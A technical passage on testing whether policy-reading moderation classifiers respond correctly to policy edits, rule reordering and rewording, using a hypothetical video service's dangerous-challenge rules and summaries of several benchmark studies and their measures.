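Removing V2 changes 130 more verdicts than removing a rule that should make no difference, so about 65% of the flags depend on V2 in particular. Another 50 posts stay flagged although no remaining rule forbids them. The service should also test the other direction by removing A1, which should change the verdict on a doctor's warning that gives the amount of cinnamon from "allowed" to "violation". A classifier that leans towards "allowed" will do well on the first test but badly on the second.

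### The order of the rules

When a team adds or removes a clause, the position of every later clause changes. Li and colleagues tested the effect of position alone by giving four models the same rules in different orders. They used GuardSet-X, a dataset in which one rule decides each case.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders | Verdicts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
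| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy is again a poor guide to consistency. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B was about as accurate in any order, yet more than a tenth of its verdicts were inconsistent. GuardReasoner-3B, which writes out its reasoning, became more accurate when the order changed. A little of DynaGuard's inconsistency may come from random sampling, which the 4B version uses regardless of the user's settings. The large standard deviations that Li and colleagues cite as a sign of arbitrary changes add no information, because any yes-or-no measure with the same averages has the same deviations.

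Li and colleagues modified DynaBench to combine both problems in one test. They shuffled the rules for half of the examples, and for 30% of the unsafe ones they removed every rule they broke and changed the correct label to "safe". DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% on the original set to 59.5% on the modified one. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.1%, probably because it usually answers "safe", which was correct more often after the modification.

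Training on varied rule lists helped somewhat. Li and colleagues trained their classifier, LPG-4B, without ever repeating a list of rules, and its score fell by less than two points, to 72.2%. But that is only 0.4 points above DynaGuard-8B on the same set, so the problem is far from solved.

### The same image under different policies

A fairer score counts an item only if the classifier gets it right both before and after a policy change. Song, Xu and colleagues built such a test for images, called PolicyShiftBench, in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026). It has 2,000 questions about 265 images, and all but three of the images are allowed under some policies and blocked under others. For example, a photograph of a naked patient may be allowed under a policy for medical education and blocked under one for a family service.

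Their measure, the Policy Shift Score, works as follows:

1. Group the questions that share an image and a category of risk.
2. In each group, list every pair of questions whose correct verdicts differ.
3. Count a pair only if both verdicts are right, and compute the share of such pairs.
4. Average the shares over all groups.

Suppose two policies allow an image and a third blocks it. Pairing the third policy with each of the others gives two pairs, and a classifier gets credit for a pair only if it is right about both policies. A classifier that is right about the third policy and one of the others scores 50%. One that always blocks scores 0%, because it is wrong about the policy that allows the image in each pair. But if half of the questions are violations, its F1 is 66.7%, because it finds all of them and half of its flags are correct.

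| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B (specialised) | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B (specialised) | 51.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a slightly higher F1 score than GPT-5.4, but it handled a policy change correctly about one-fourteenth as often. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs, so scores of 3% or 4% mean the verdict hardly ever changes with the policy.

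Song and colleagues trained their own model, the last in the table, on matched pairs in which one policy allows an image and another blocks it. They added a penalty for cases where the model's score for "unsafe" was not clearly higher under the blocking policy. Without that penalty, F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, even with the same kind of training examples. Specialised training therefore doesn't have to weaken a model's response to policy changes, despite what the DynaGuard result might suggest. The effect depends on whether the training includes such changes.

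To produce the correct labels, three models described each image in terms of simple attributes, such as "real weapon" or "medical context", and code applied the policy to the majority answer. People who judged the images without seeing these labels agreed with them 88% of the time on policies related to the training data and 90% on new ones, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

### Policies that contradict the training

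In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested policies at the extremes, where general notions of harm help least. They wrote five policies for the same 62 pairs of images. The strictest forbids kissing, and the most permissive allows every image in the set.

Under the permissive policy, a classifier that followed the text would allow every image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B allowed 47.5% of the images, and QwenGuard-7B, a specialised model, allowed only 16.1%. Llama Guard allowed all of them, but it also scored zero under three of the other four policies, so it was apparently answering "safe" almost regardless of the policy. An operator who tested only the permissive policy would therefore have chosen Llama Guard, the classifier whose answers depended least on the policy.

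Piao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on labels from one policy at a time. After training on the permissive policy, the model scored 100% under that policy and 0% under the other four. The effect was much milder when they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own answers reach the correct verdict. That version scored 65.7% under the strictest policy. The image set is small, and scores under different policies aren't directly comparable because F1 depends on how many images each policy forbids, but the drop to 0% is too large for either of these to explain.

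SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B's developers trained it by reinforcement learning to follow different policies, but it scored only 4.0% on PolicyShiftBench, a different test from theirs. Operators should test a classifier on their own policy changes, whatever its developer reports about adaptability.

### Many rules in one prompt

A classifier that follows a change to a rule tested alone can still fail when that rule is one of thirty. SafePyramid pairs each conversation with three policies, which have about 16, 29 and 33 rules. About half the rules in the first policy are distractors, which concern the topic but don't apply. The third policy uses invented terms so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training.

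The next table compares how often a model named exactly the broken rules when it read the whole policy ("together") and when it judged one rule at a time ("singly").

| Policy | GPT-5.5, together | GPT-5.5, singly | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, together | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 47.8% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
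| Invented terms | 12.9% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

If errors on the 29 rules of the second policy were independent and all rules were equally difficult, the rise from 2.0% to 42.3% would mean that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b went from judging about 87% of the rules correctly to about 97%. But the comparison changes two things at once, because the model judged rules one at a time and Zhang and colleagues had also sorted the context for each rule. Judging rules one at a time helped much less with invented terms, and it made GPT-5.5 worse on independent rules.

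Zhang and colleagues traced many of the errors on the second policy to exceptions. A model applies an exception because a phrase resembles its condition, even though the rest of the conversation rules it out. Version 8 edits an exception, so the video service should expect this kind of error. The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how trained reviewers would score on the same policies.

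Whole policies can also interfere with each other. This would explain why OpenAI found that accuracy fell slightly with each added policy, though it gives no figures. If the video service added a policy on fireworks to the same prompt, verdicts on the cinnamon challenge could change even though nobody had changed the rules on challenges. The service can measure this by running the same posts with and without the fireworks policy. It would need to repeat the test whenever either policy changed, which is a good reason to limit each prompt to one subject.

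### Locality and strictness on the video service

The change from version 7 to version 8 should affect only news reports that contain details a viewer could copy. The best places to look for other effects are posts that resemble these reports but have a different correct verdict, or the same verdict for a different reason.

| Post | Version 7 | Version 8 | Likely cause of a wrong verdict under version 8 |
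|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster's clip, with the amount and time limit | Allowed, A2 | Violation, V2 | The edit has no effect |
| Same clip without those details | Allowed, A2 | Allowed, A2 | The classifier treats all news about challenges as suspect |
| Doctor's warning with both details | Allowed, A1 | Allowed, A1 | The condition in A2 spreads to A1 |
| Baking video that uses a spoonful of cinnamon | Allowed | Allowed | The new example makes "cinnamon" and an amount look like a violation |
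| Video urging viewers to join, with no amounts | Violation, V1 | Violation, V1 | The classifier treats missing details as grounds for an exception |

To estimate how often the edit reaches too far, the service also needs a random sample. Suppose it takes 10,000 posts that are not news reports about challenges. Two runs under version 7 disagree on 8 of them, while a run under version 7 and one under version 8 disagree on 23. The excess flip rate is 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%. Across the 998,000 such posts in a day, that makes about 1,500 unintended changes, five times as many as the 300 intended ones. (Re-certification has to settle how large the sample should be and what rate is acceptable.)

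The strictness test looks only for posts that change from "violation" to "allowed", which a stricter policy should never cause. The last row of the table shows how this could happen. A2 now refers to reports that "leave out details a viewer could copy", so the classifier could wrongly allow a video that urges viewers to join but leaves out the amounts.

Suppose the service takes 5,000 posts that the classifier flagged under version 7 of the policy and runs them under version 8, and 60 come back as "allowed". If random variation between runs would also turn 25 to "allowed" in a second run under version 7, the edit accounts for the other 35, or 0.7% of the posts.

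Neither test needs people to decide whether the verdicts are right. The locality test only requires knowing whether a post is a news report about a challenge, and the strictness test requires no labels, so the service can run both on far more posts than reviewers could read. But a classifier that ignored the policy would pass both tests, so the service also has to test that the 300 intended changes take place.

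### One question for each clause

Locality can also come from the design of the system. Instead of giving the model the whole policy, the service asks a separate yes-or-no question for each clause, and ordinary code combines the answers. Saeidi, Yazdani and Vlachos (2021), in *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering*, used an early form of this approach to check compliance with policies. Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering*, applied it to posts and comments on social media. For the video service, there would be six questions:

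- *D*: Does the post concern a dangerous challenge?
- *U*: Does it urge people to take part?
- *S*: Does it give steps, amounts or materials?
- *W*: Is it a warning or safety advice?
- *N*: Is it a news report about a challenge?
- *K*: Does it contain details a viewer could copy?

The code for the two versions would be:

*version 7: violation = D and (U or S) and not W and not N*

*version 8: violation = D and (U or S) and not W and not (N and not K)*

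For the broadcaster's clip, the answers to *D*, *S*, *N* and *K* are yes and the other two are no. Version 7 allows the clip because *N* is yes. Under version 8, the exception applies only if *K* is no, so the clip is a violation.

With the same six answers, the two versions can give different verdicts only when *N* and *K* are both yes. Every other post keeps its verdict, and no post can go from "violation" to "allowed". The service can also calculate the effect of the edit before it goes live by asking the new question, *K*, about the day's 2,000 news reports and applying both lines of code to the stored answers. The decision record improves too, because the answer to *N* now helps determine the verdict, whereas a rule number that a model writes beside its verdict may have no effect on it.

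The evidence that this works is encouraging but limited. Mullick and colleagues, then at LinkedIn, compared classifiers at settings where 95% of flags were correct. Their classifier found more of the violations on two of their own datasets, one for hate speech and one for commercial spam. Zhang and colleagues saw gains from judging rules one at a time, which suggests that the approach also helps smaller models. Song and colleagues divided the work in the same way to produce their answer key, with models describing the image and code applying the policy.

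If a question and a post take 400 tokens together, asking all six questions about every post uses three times as many tokens as the single prompt and raises the daily bill to $24 with Zentropi's small model or $6,000 with GPT-5.4. The service can avoid this by asking *D* first and stopping if the answer is no. If 10,000 posts a day concern a dangerous challenge, the service then uses about half as many tokens as with the single prompt. The disadvantage is that a wrong "no" to *D* ends the check.

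Errors can also accumulate. If each answer is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, all six answers are right for 83% of posts, although not every wrong answer changes the verdict. The method also suits policies that divide into separate parts, and Mullick and colleagues describe the themes of their policies as "loosely coupled". Sarcasm or an implied invitation may depend on the whole post and not show up in any single answer.

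The questions are still text that a language model interprets. If the policy team rewrites *K*, the classifier may keep answering the old question, and no code can prevent that. At least *K* is small, which makes it easier to test. *Asking For It* (2025), which treats the moderation of online communities as question answering about their rules, reports that its models performed worse on rules they had not seen in training but still outperformed earlier models.

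A rules engine offers a less complete separation. OpenAI describes how Osprey, an open-source engine from ROOST, can handle clear cases with fixed conditions and call gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous ones. The engine logs which rule called the model and which category the model returned. Anyone can then compute the effect of editing a fixed condition, but an edit to the policy text still needs the tests above.

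### When it is right to depart from the letter

Some legal philosophers have long argued that a verdict can depart from a rule's text without being an error, though such verdicts have counted as errors so far. H. L. A. Hart, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but its words alone don't settle whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), adds that a rule can give the wrong result even when its words are clear, because rules generalise and so cover some cases that fall outside their purpose and miss others that fall within it.

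Version 8 does both. Its purpose is to stop viewers from copying dangerous stunts. In one post, a mother complains that classmates made her son swallow a spoonful of cinnamon within a minute. Because she gives the amount and her post is neither a warning nor a news report, it breaks V2 as written, though hardly anyone would take it as an instruction. Another user's post opens a set of instructions with "Warning: never do the following", so A1 exempts it. A classifier that judged by purpose would allow the first post and flag the second, and most people at the service would probably agree with both decisions.

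Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares rules and standards by the effort they take to write and apply. A rule such as "no more than 50 kilometres an hour" takes more work to write than a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed", but someone has to work out what the standard means in each case. Rules therefore save effort when similar cases are frequent. A language model weakens this argument, because applying either kind of text to a million posts costs about the same. It is still true, as Kaplow also argues, that people comply more easily when they can find out beforehand what is required. A broadcaster editing a clip, for example, needs to know which details to cut.

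Judging by purpose works best for rare and varied cases that the policy team didn't foresee, such as a new dare or an exception used as cover. It works less well for common cases, where users need to plan and the team has already made a deliberate choice. Schauer also defends rules as a way to allocate power, because someone who must follow a rule even when it seems wrong can't substitute their own judgment for the rule-maker's. If a classifier departs from version 8, what the service allows depends on the notion of harm the model acquired in training instead of on the head of policy's decision.

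The effect of an edit also becomes harder to predict. Suppose the classifier judged partly by purpose all along and, under version 7, already flagged 120 of the 300 news reports that contain details a viewer could copy. Version 8 can then add only 180 of the expected 300. Suppose version 8 also leads the classifier to flag 90 reports that leave out such details but make the stunt look like fun. The team sees 270 newly flagged reports, which is within the forecast of 230 to 370, even though version 8 allows a third of them.

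The total alone would not reveal this. The service has to check how the classifier treats the affected posts before the edit, and reviewers have to read a sample of the new flags after it. If they find departures from the policy that they agree with, such as the flag on the fake warning, the team can add them to the policy as a new clause. The clause then has a version number and an owner, and the service can test it like any other edit.

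## Testing whether rewording alone changes the verdicts

A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its verdicts when the policy's meaning stays the same. Suppose an editor at the video service rewords rule A2 of version 8 without intending to change any verdicts. The rule used to require news reports to "leave out details a viewer could copy", and now requires them to "omit details that a viewer could imitate".

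An engineer can prove that a rewording of a fixed rule leaves its verdicts unchanged. For example, checking all four combinations of answers shows that the condition "not W and not N" in the code for version 7 gives the same result as "not (W or N)". No such proof exists for a policy prompt, so the service has to run both wordings on a sample of posts and count the verdicts that differ.

The count of changed verdicts needs two controls, because some verdicts change between runs even when the text stays the same, and a classifier that ignored the policy would pass the test with no changed verdicts. Weng and colleagues included both controls in an experiment on rewording.

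### Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning

The models in the experiment judge the conduct of AI agents, not users' posts. Each item is a trajectory, a record of what an agent was asked to do and what it did. Each model reads the trajectory along with a policy that lists six kinds of unsafe conduct, such as helping with fraud, and answers "safe" or "unsafe".

The researchers drew 300 trajectories from the public test set ASSEBench and 200 from another, R-Judge. People had labelled each ASSEBench trajectory twice, once under a strict standard and once under a lenient one. The ASSEBench sample has 150 clear trajectories, where the two labels agree, and 150 ambiguous ones, where they differ. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 trajectories. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 each, and Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, of which 245 were usable. The researchers later added GPT-5.6 Sol, a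 much more capable model, on 200.

Another language model rewrote the policy in three ways that should preserve its meaning. In the video service's prompt, the equivalents would be:

- Sentence structure: "Details a viewer could copy must be left out of news reports about a challenge."
- Synonyms: "omit" for "leave out".
- Exceptions first: rules A1 and A2 move above V1 and V2.

Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six dimensions. The questions in the table apply them to rule A2.

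| Dimension | Question about the new wording |
|---|---|
| Force | Is the rule as binding as before? |
| Scope | Does it cover the same posts? |
| Exceptions | Do the same exceptions apply under the same conditions? |
| Burden of proof | Does the same party have to show that a condition is met? |
| Default | Is the verdict the same when the post leaves the matter open? |
| Threshold | Does it take the same amount of detail to make a violation? |

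A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six dimensions preserved. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the model redid the others until they passed. The annotators may still have missed some differences in meaning. In Weng and colleagues' example of a synonym rewrite, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "authorization" becomes "consent". A lawyer might object to both substitutions, so some changed verdicts may be reasonable responses to such differences.

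To measure jitter, the researchers ran the unchanged prompt three times at temperature 0 and counted how often two runs disagreed. The excess flip rate is then

*P(v ≠ v′) − P(v₁ ≠ v₂)*

where *v* and *v′* are the verdicts on one item under the old and new texts, and *v₁* and *v₂* are the verdicts from two runs of the old text.

### What the rewrites changed

All figures except those for jitter are excess flip rates.

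| Model | Jitter | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions first | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Subtracting the jitter reverses which of the two models appears more sensitive to wording. GPT-5.4-mini's flip rate drops from about 7.9% of comparisons to 1.1%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, because most of its flips would have happened with the old text too. Claude Haiku's rate drops only from about 4.3% to 3.6%.

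Moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 9.1% has a wide margin of error, from 3.2% to 14.6%, but the effect was 9.5% when the researchers collected new data later. Moving the exceptions was also the most disruptive equivalent rewrite for both models on a third test set, at 4.6% and 4.1%. Gemini's 10.4% for sentence structure is the highest figure in the table, but it fell to 2.1% in the later collection, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The video service should therefore be especially careful about where it puts its A rules in the prompt.

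In one case, an agent had republished public-health information on a blog, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek also answered "safe" in all three runs with the original policy and in the version with changed sentence structure. When the policy used synonyms or put the exceptions first, DeepSeek answered "unsafe" and cited the blog's use of copyrighted material. That explanation sounds sensible, so a reviewer who saw only that decision record would have no reason to suspect that the policy's wording had affected the verdict.

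Rewriting a prompt can also lead the model to give a malformed answer. Among Gemini's 245 usable items, 153 of the 735 comparisons with equivalent rewrites failed for this reason. Counting each of those failures as a flip raises Gemini's excess rate from 7.6% to 26.6%.

The negative rates in the table may partly come from the method. Weng and colleagues use the majority of the three original runs as an item's reference verdict. If they compared each rewrite with that majority, then subtracting the disagreement rate between single runs removed too much. For example, if an item gets "unsafe" in 90% of runs under either text, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 12% of the time. A harmless rewrite would then appear to have an excess flip rate of −6%. The rates for models with high jitter, including GPT-5.6 Sol, may therefore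 be somewhat too low. A service can avoid this problem by comparing single runs with single runs.

### Checking that the models use the policy at all

For the second control, the researchers wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six kinds of conduct. The strict one tells the model to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one tells it to lean towards "safe". Each model judged 200 trajectories under both policies.

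| Model | Verdicts that flipped | From unsafe to safe | From safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

Only one of the 516 flips went in the wrong direction, so GPT-5.6 Sol's stability under rewording doesn't come from ignoring the text. It is harder to tell whether there were too many flips. On clear trajectories, which people labeled the same under a strict and a lenient standard, the four original models still changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts. Some of those changes may be right, because the human standards differed from these two policy texts. But flipping in the correct direction doesn't by itself show that a model applies the new threshold accurately.

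The switch from strict to lenient had several times the effect of any equivalent rewrite. That doesn't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the models respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength", though the conclusion fits small changes better. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" produced an excess flip rate of 4.9% for Claude Haiku and none for DeepSeek, while moving the exceptions produced 6.4% and 9.1%. Version 8 is also a small change, so the video service may not be able to distinguish its effect from the effect of wording.

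### Version numbers and review notes

Notes about versions and reviews flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, based on 200 trajectories per model. These rates include jitter, so they overstate the effect of the notes. The "Difference" column below subtracts the jitter roughly, because the researchers measured it on a different selection of items.

| Model | Flips with added notes | Jitter | Difference | To unsafe / to safe |
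|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7% | 16 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 7 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 9 / 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3 / 2 |

The effect is probably a few percent at most. Of the 43 flips, 35 went from safe to unsafe, which is some evidence that the effect is real. The advice to keep such notes out of the prompt still holds, because they don't help the classifier.

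### Flips on clear cases and the composite score

A flip on a borderline case is less worrying than one on a case that people find easy. Weng and colleagues therefore call a flip unreasonable if it occurs on a clear trajectory under an equivalent rewrite. The share of all flips that are unreasonable ranges from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 43% for DeepSeek. It is 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model has no excess flips.

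These two results for GPT-5.6 Sol don't conflict, because the 31% is a share of flips, not of verdicts, and the flips include jitter. Suppose that rewording had no effect on a model and that its random flips fell evenly on all items and rewrites. In the smaller sample, 100 of the 150 ASSEBench trajectories are clear, and three of the five rewrites are equivalent ones. The share would then be

100/150 × 3/5 = 40%

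A model that never responds to wording could therefore have a higher share than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4-mini judged equal numbers of clear and ambiguous trajectories, so the same calculation gives it 30%, and part of its advantage comes from the sample. The 31% shows that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes changes its verdict on easy cases, but jitter alone could cause these changes.

The excess flip rate on clear trajectories is a better measure because it removes the jitter. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini. All four rates were distinguishable from zero, so rewording changes some verdicts on clear trajectories, at least for the cheaper models. The paper gives no such figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

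The flaw in the share carries over into the Policy Invariance Score, which combines the results in one number:

*score = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U))*

*E* is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. *D* is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and *U* is the share of unreasonable flips. The next table shows how much *E* and *U* lower each model's score.

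| Model | Lost to *E* | Lost to *U* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

*E* has the largest weight but little effect on the score, because it is a few percent while *U* is tens of percent. GPT-5.6 Sol loses no points for rewording and is still labeled "fragile". If all the weight were on *E*, the model would score a perfect 1. The researchers say that the weights reflect their own judgment of how serious each failure is, and that nobody has checked them against real consequences. They chose the factor of 5 so that the worst result, Gemini's when unreadable answers count as flips, would be near zero, at 0.03. Without that factor, GPT-5.4-mini would score 0.94 and Gemini 0.81, instead of 0.70 and 0.03.

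The score is one line of a longer form called the Judge Card, and the rest of the form is more useful. It records the model snapshot and date, the policy, the sampled items, the temperature and output format, the number of reruns, and the jitter. It also lists the excess flip rate for each kind of rewrite with its margin of error, the strict-to-lenient flips in each direction, and the unreadable answers. The video service could complete a card for each release and compare the separate figures. It would also need to renew the cards, because scores can change between data collections. DeepSeek's rose from 0.28 to 0.48 when the researchers collected the data again.

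### How far the results carry over

Changing the policy text can reverse the ranking of the models. Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy organised around ASSEBench's risk categories. GPT-5.4-mini, which had been the steadiest of the four cheaper models, had the highest excess flip rate under this policy, at 6.1%, and Claude Haiku had the lowest, at 0.5%.

The models also flip on mostly different trajectories. For any two models, fewer than 20% of the trajectories that flipped in either one flipped in both. The researchers suggest that a majority vote of several models could therefore be steadier than any one model. Their argument that two of three models would have to flip together to change the result holds only when all three agreed at first, because a single flip can reverse a two-to-one vote. Such votes are common with these models. Under the original policy, GPT-5.4-mini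 and Gemini agreed on only 63% of verdicts.

The percentages can't be used to predict results for the video service. Both policies were short and in English, and the verdicts were binary. The researchers say they can't speak for policies with hundreds of clauses or special legal terms. The five models, unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, weren't built to read policies, and an agent's trajectory is a different kind of text from a caption. The experiment also didn't test changes in formatting, although Palla and colleagues warn that replacing paragraphs with bullet points can change a model's output.

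The samples were too small for the video service's purposes in any case. The researchers calculated that, with 5% jitter, it takes about 185 items to detect an excess flip rate of 5%, and 477 to detect one of 3%. An excess of 0.1%, which is 1,000 verdicts a day at the service, would have gone unnoticed.

### One policy in several forms

The Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues used real posts, but it tested more than rewording. They gave models the label definitions from Bluesky's policy, either alone or with the reasons behind the rules, detailed rules for each label, or both. The reasons and detailed rules add content, so a flip between versions may be an improvement.

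On 1,000 random posts, two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, kept the same flagging decision across all four forms for 95% and 96% of posts. Each model changed its decision on the other 40 to 50 posts, more than the 27 posts in the sample that were unsafe. The study doesn't report jitter, so some of those changes may have nothing to do with the policy.

Majumdar and colleagues also tested a version of the policy that kept only the definitions and replaced the rest with examples of past decisions, ten for each label. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 chose the same label with both versions 82.4% of the time. In 27 cases, it answered "safe" with the full policy but gave an unsafe label with the examples. Human annotators agreed with the "safe" label in 22 of those cases.

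Changing the examples affected the verdicts even when the definitions stayed the same. Ten models wrongly flagged an average of 13.6% of the harmless random posts when given typical examples of each label, 17.2% with randomly chosen examples, and 28.7% with examples picked for their similarity to the post under review. The video service should therefore never class a change of example as editorial, even though an engineer who swaps one to settle a complaint may consider it minor.

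### A test for editorial changes

The video service can apply the same method to the edit that replaces "leave out details a viewer could copy" with "omit details that a viewer could imitate".

1. Check the meaning. The two approvers answer the six questions separately before they see any test results. If either finds a difference, the edit is not editorial.

2. Choose two samples. One is 10,000 random posts, to catch effects anywhere on the service. The other is 2,000 news reports about challenges, because those are the posts that the edited words concern. In 10,000 random posts there would be only about 20 such reports.

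3. Run the old text twice and the new text once. The model snapshot and settings stay the same, and the server mixes the three sets of requests so that changes in its load affect them equally.

4. Subtract the jitter. The service compares the first old run with the second, then the first old run with the new one. It counts unreadable answers separately.

5. Inspect the flips. Two reviewers judge every post that flipped in either comparison, without seeing the classifier's verdicts. If they agree, the post is a clear case. They don't need to read the thousands of posts that didn't flip.

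The results might look like this.

| Sample | Old text, two runs | Old text and new text | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random posts | 8 flips | 11 flips | 3, or 0.03% |
| 2,000 news reports | 14 flips | 74 flips | 60, or 3.0% |
| Clear cases among those reports | 4 flips | 46 flips | 42, or 2.1% |

In the random sample, three extra flips could easily be chance, and the edit would seem harmless. Among the news reports, the edit changes 60 verdicts beyond the jitter, a fifth of the 300 that version 8 was meant to change. Most are on posts the reviewers found easy. The direction of the flips may explain why. If nearly all go from "violation" to "allowed", the model may be reading "imitate" more narrowly than "copy", so that an amount of cinnamon no longer counts. The service should look at each direction separately anyway, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the total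 of flagged posts.

The simplest response is to drop the edit. It only made the prose smoother, and the team can make the same change in the public policy without changing the prompt. If the team still wants the new wording in the prompt, the edit becomes a substantive change and needs full re-certification.

6. Repeat the test for each model. If the comment prompt runs on a smaller model, a wording that is harmless in the video prompt may still flip comments, so each prompt needs its own run on its own model. The team should also keep a few equivalent wordings of the current policy and run them whenever it considers a new snapshot. If the wordings agree on the old model but not on the new one, the new model is more sensitive to wording, and the team will learn this before anyone has edited the policy.

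## Re-certifying the classifier before a new policy version goes live

Version 8 is a substantive change, so the video service must re-certify the classifier before releasing it. An engineer could re-certify a fixed rule in an afternoon by running the old and new code over last month's posts and listing exactly which verdicts differ. With a policy-reading classifier, some verdicts on that list would differ only because of jitter, and somebody would have to read each listed post to know whether the new verdict is right. The service therefore checks a sample of posts, and it has to decide beforehand how many errors it will accept and how large the sample must be to detect more than that. As before, the service's figures are invented.

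### Labels made under the old version

A label in the gold set is correct only for the policy version that the reviewer applied. If the team tested version 8 against labels made under version 7, a classifier that followed the new rule would be marked wrong on every news report with copyable details, and one that ignored the edit would be marked right.

OpenAI ran into this problem when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard on its moderation data from 2022. It gave the model its current internal policies but adapted one of them to account for later changes, so that the policy fit the old labels. That is reasonable for comparing models on the same data, but the video service needs to know how the classifier will behave under the policy it is about to enforce, so it has to update the labels to match that policy.

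Suppose the gold set has 2,060 posts, of which 300 are news reports about challenges. An analyst sorts the posts by whether and how their verdicts should change under version 8.

| Group | Example | Posts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must change | A report that gives the amount and the time limit | 40 | Two reviewers relabel the post under version 8 |
| Must not change | A report without such details, or a video of the dare | 2,000 | The old label stands |
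| Unclear | A report that mentions "a spoonful of a kitchen spice" but no time limit | 20 | Two reviewers relabel the post, and the policy owner decides if they differ |

The reviewers see neither the old label nor the analyst's group. They should also read a random sample of 200 posts whose labels must not change, in case the analyst missed an effect of the edit. The service keeps the old labels alongside the new ones because it still needs the version 7 labels to judge an appeal against an October verdict or to retest the old release.

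The 20 unclear posts don't count towards the pass mark, because a score on posts that divide trained reviewers would mostly measure luck. But having half as many unclear posts as clear ones suggests that the phrase "details a viewer could copy" is too vague. The policy owner's decisions on the unclear posts can become examples in the prompt. OpenAI also recommends adding a route to manual review for cases that remain ambiguous.

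Forty posts that must change are too few for a test. If the classifier flagged 35 of them, its true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. To get 400, reviewers have to find another 360. Since 15% of news reports about challenges give copyable details, that means reading about 2,400 more reports. In *SafeChat*, a talk about the moderation system at the delivery company DoorDash, Pereira suggests about 1,000 examples as a practical size for a test marked by people. When DoorDash asked people to mark more, they stopped paying attention and gave arbitrary answers. The video service can keep each person's share below 1,000 by dividing the work among five people. With two reviewers for each report, the 4,800 judgments come to 960 per person.

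### Posts that must change

The first candidate for the release is revision 30 of the video prompt, which has the new wording of rule A2 but no new example. It flags 352 (88%) of the 400 news reports with copyable details.

Another 400 reports would give a somewhat different figure, so the service sets its pass mark on the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which must reach 85%. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a share like this one. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of posts and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

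*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

With *p* = 0.88 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from 84.4% to 90.8%, so revision 30 fails. (The simpler textbook formula gives 84.8% to 91.2%. It breaks down near the extremes, where 400 flags out of 400 would produce an interval of no width at all.)

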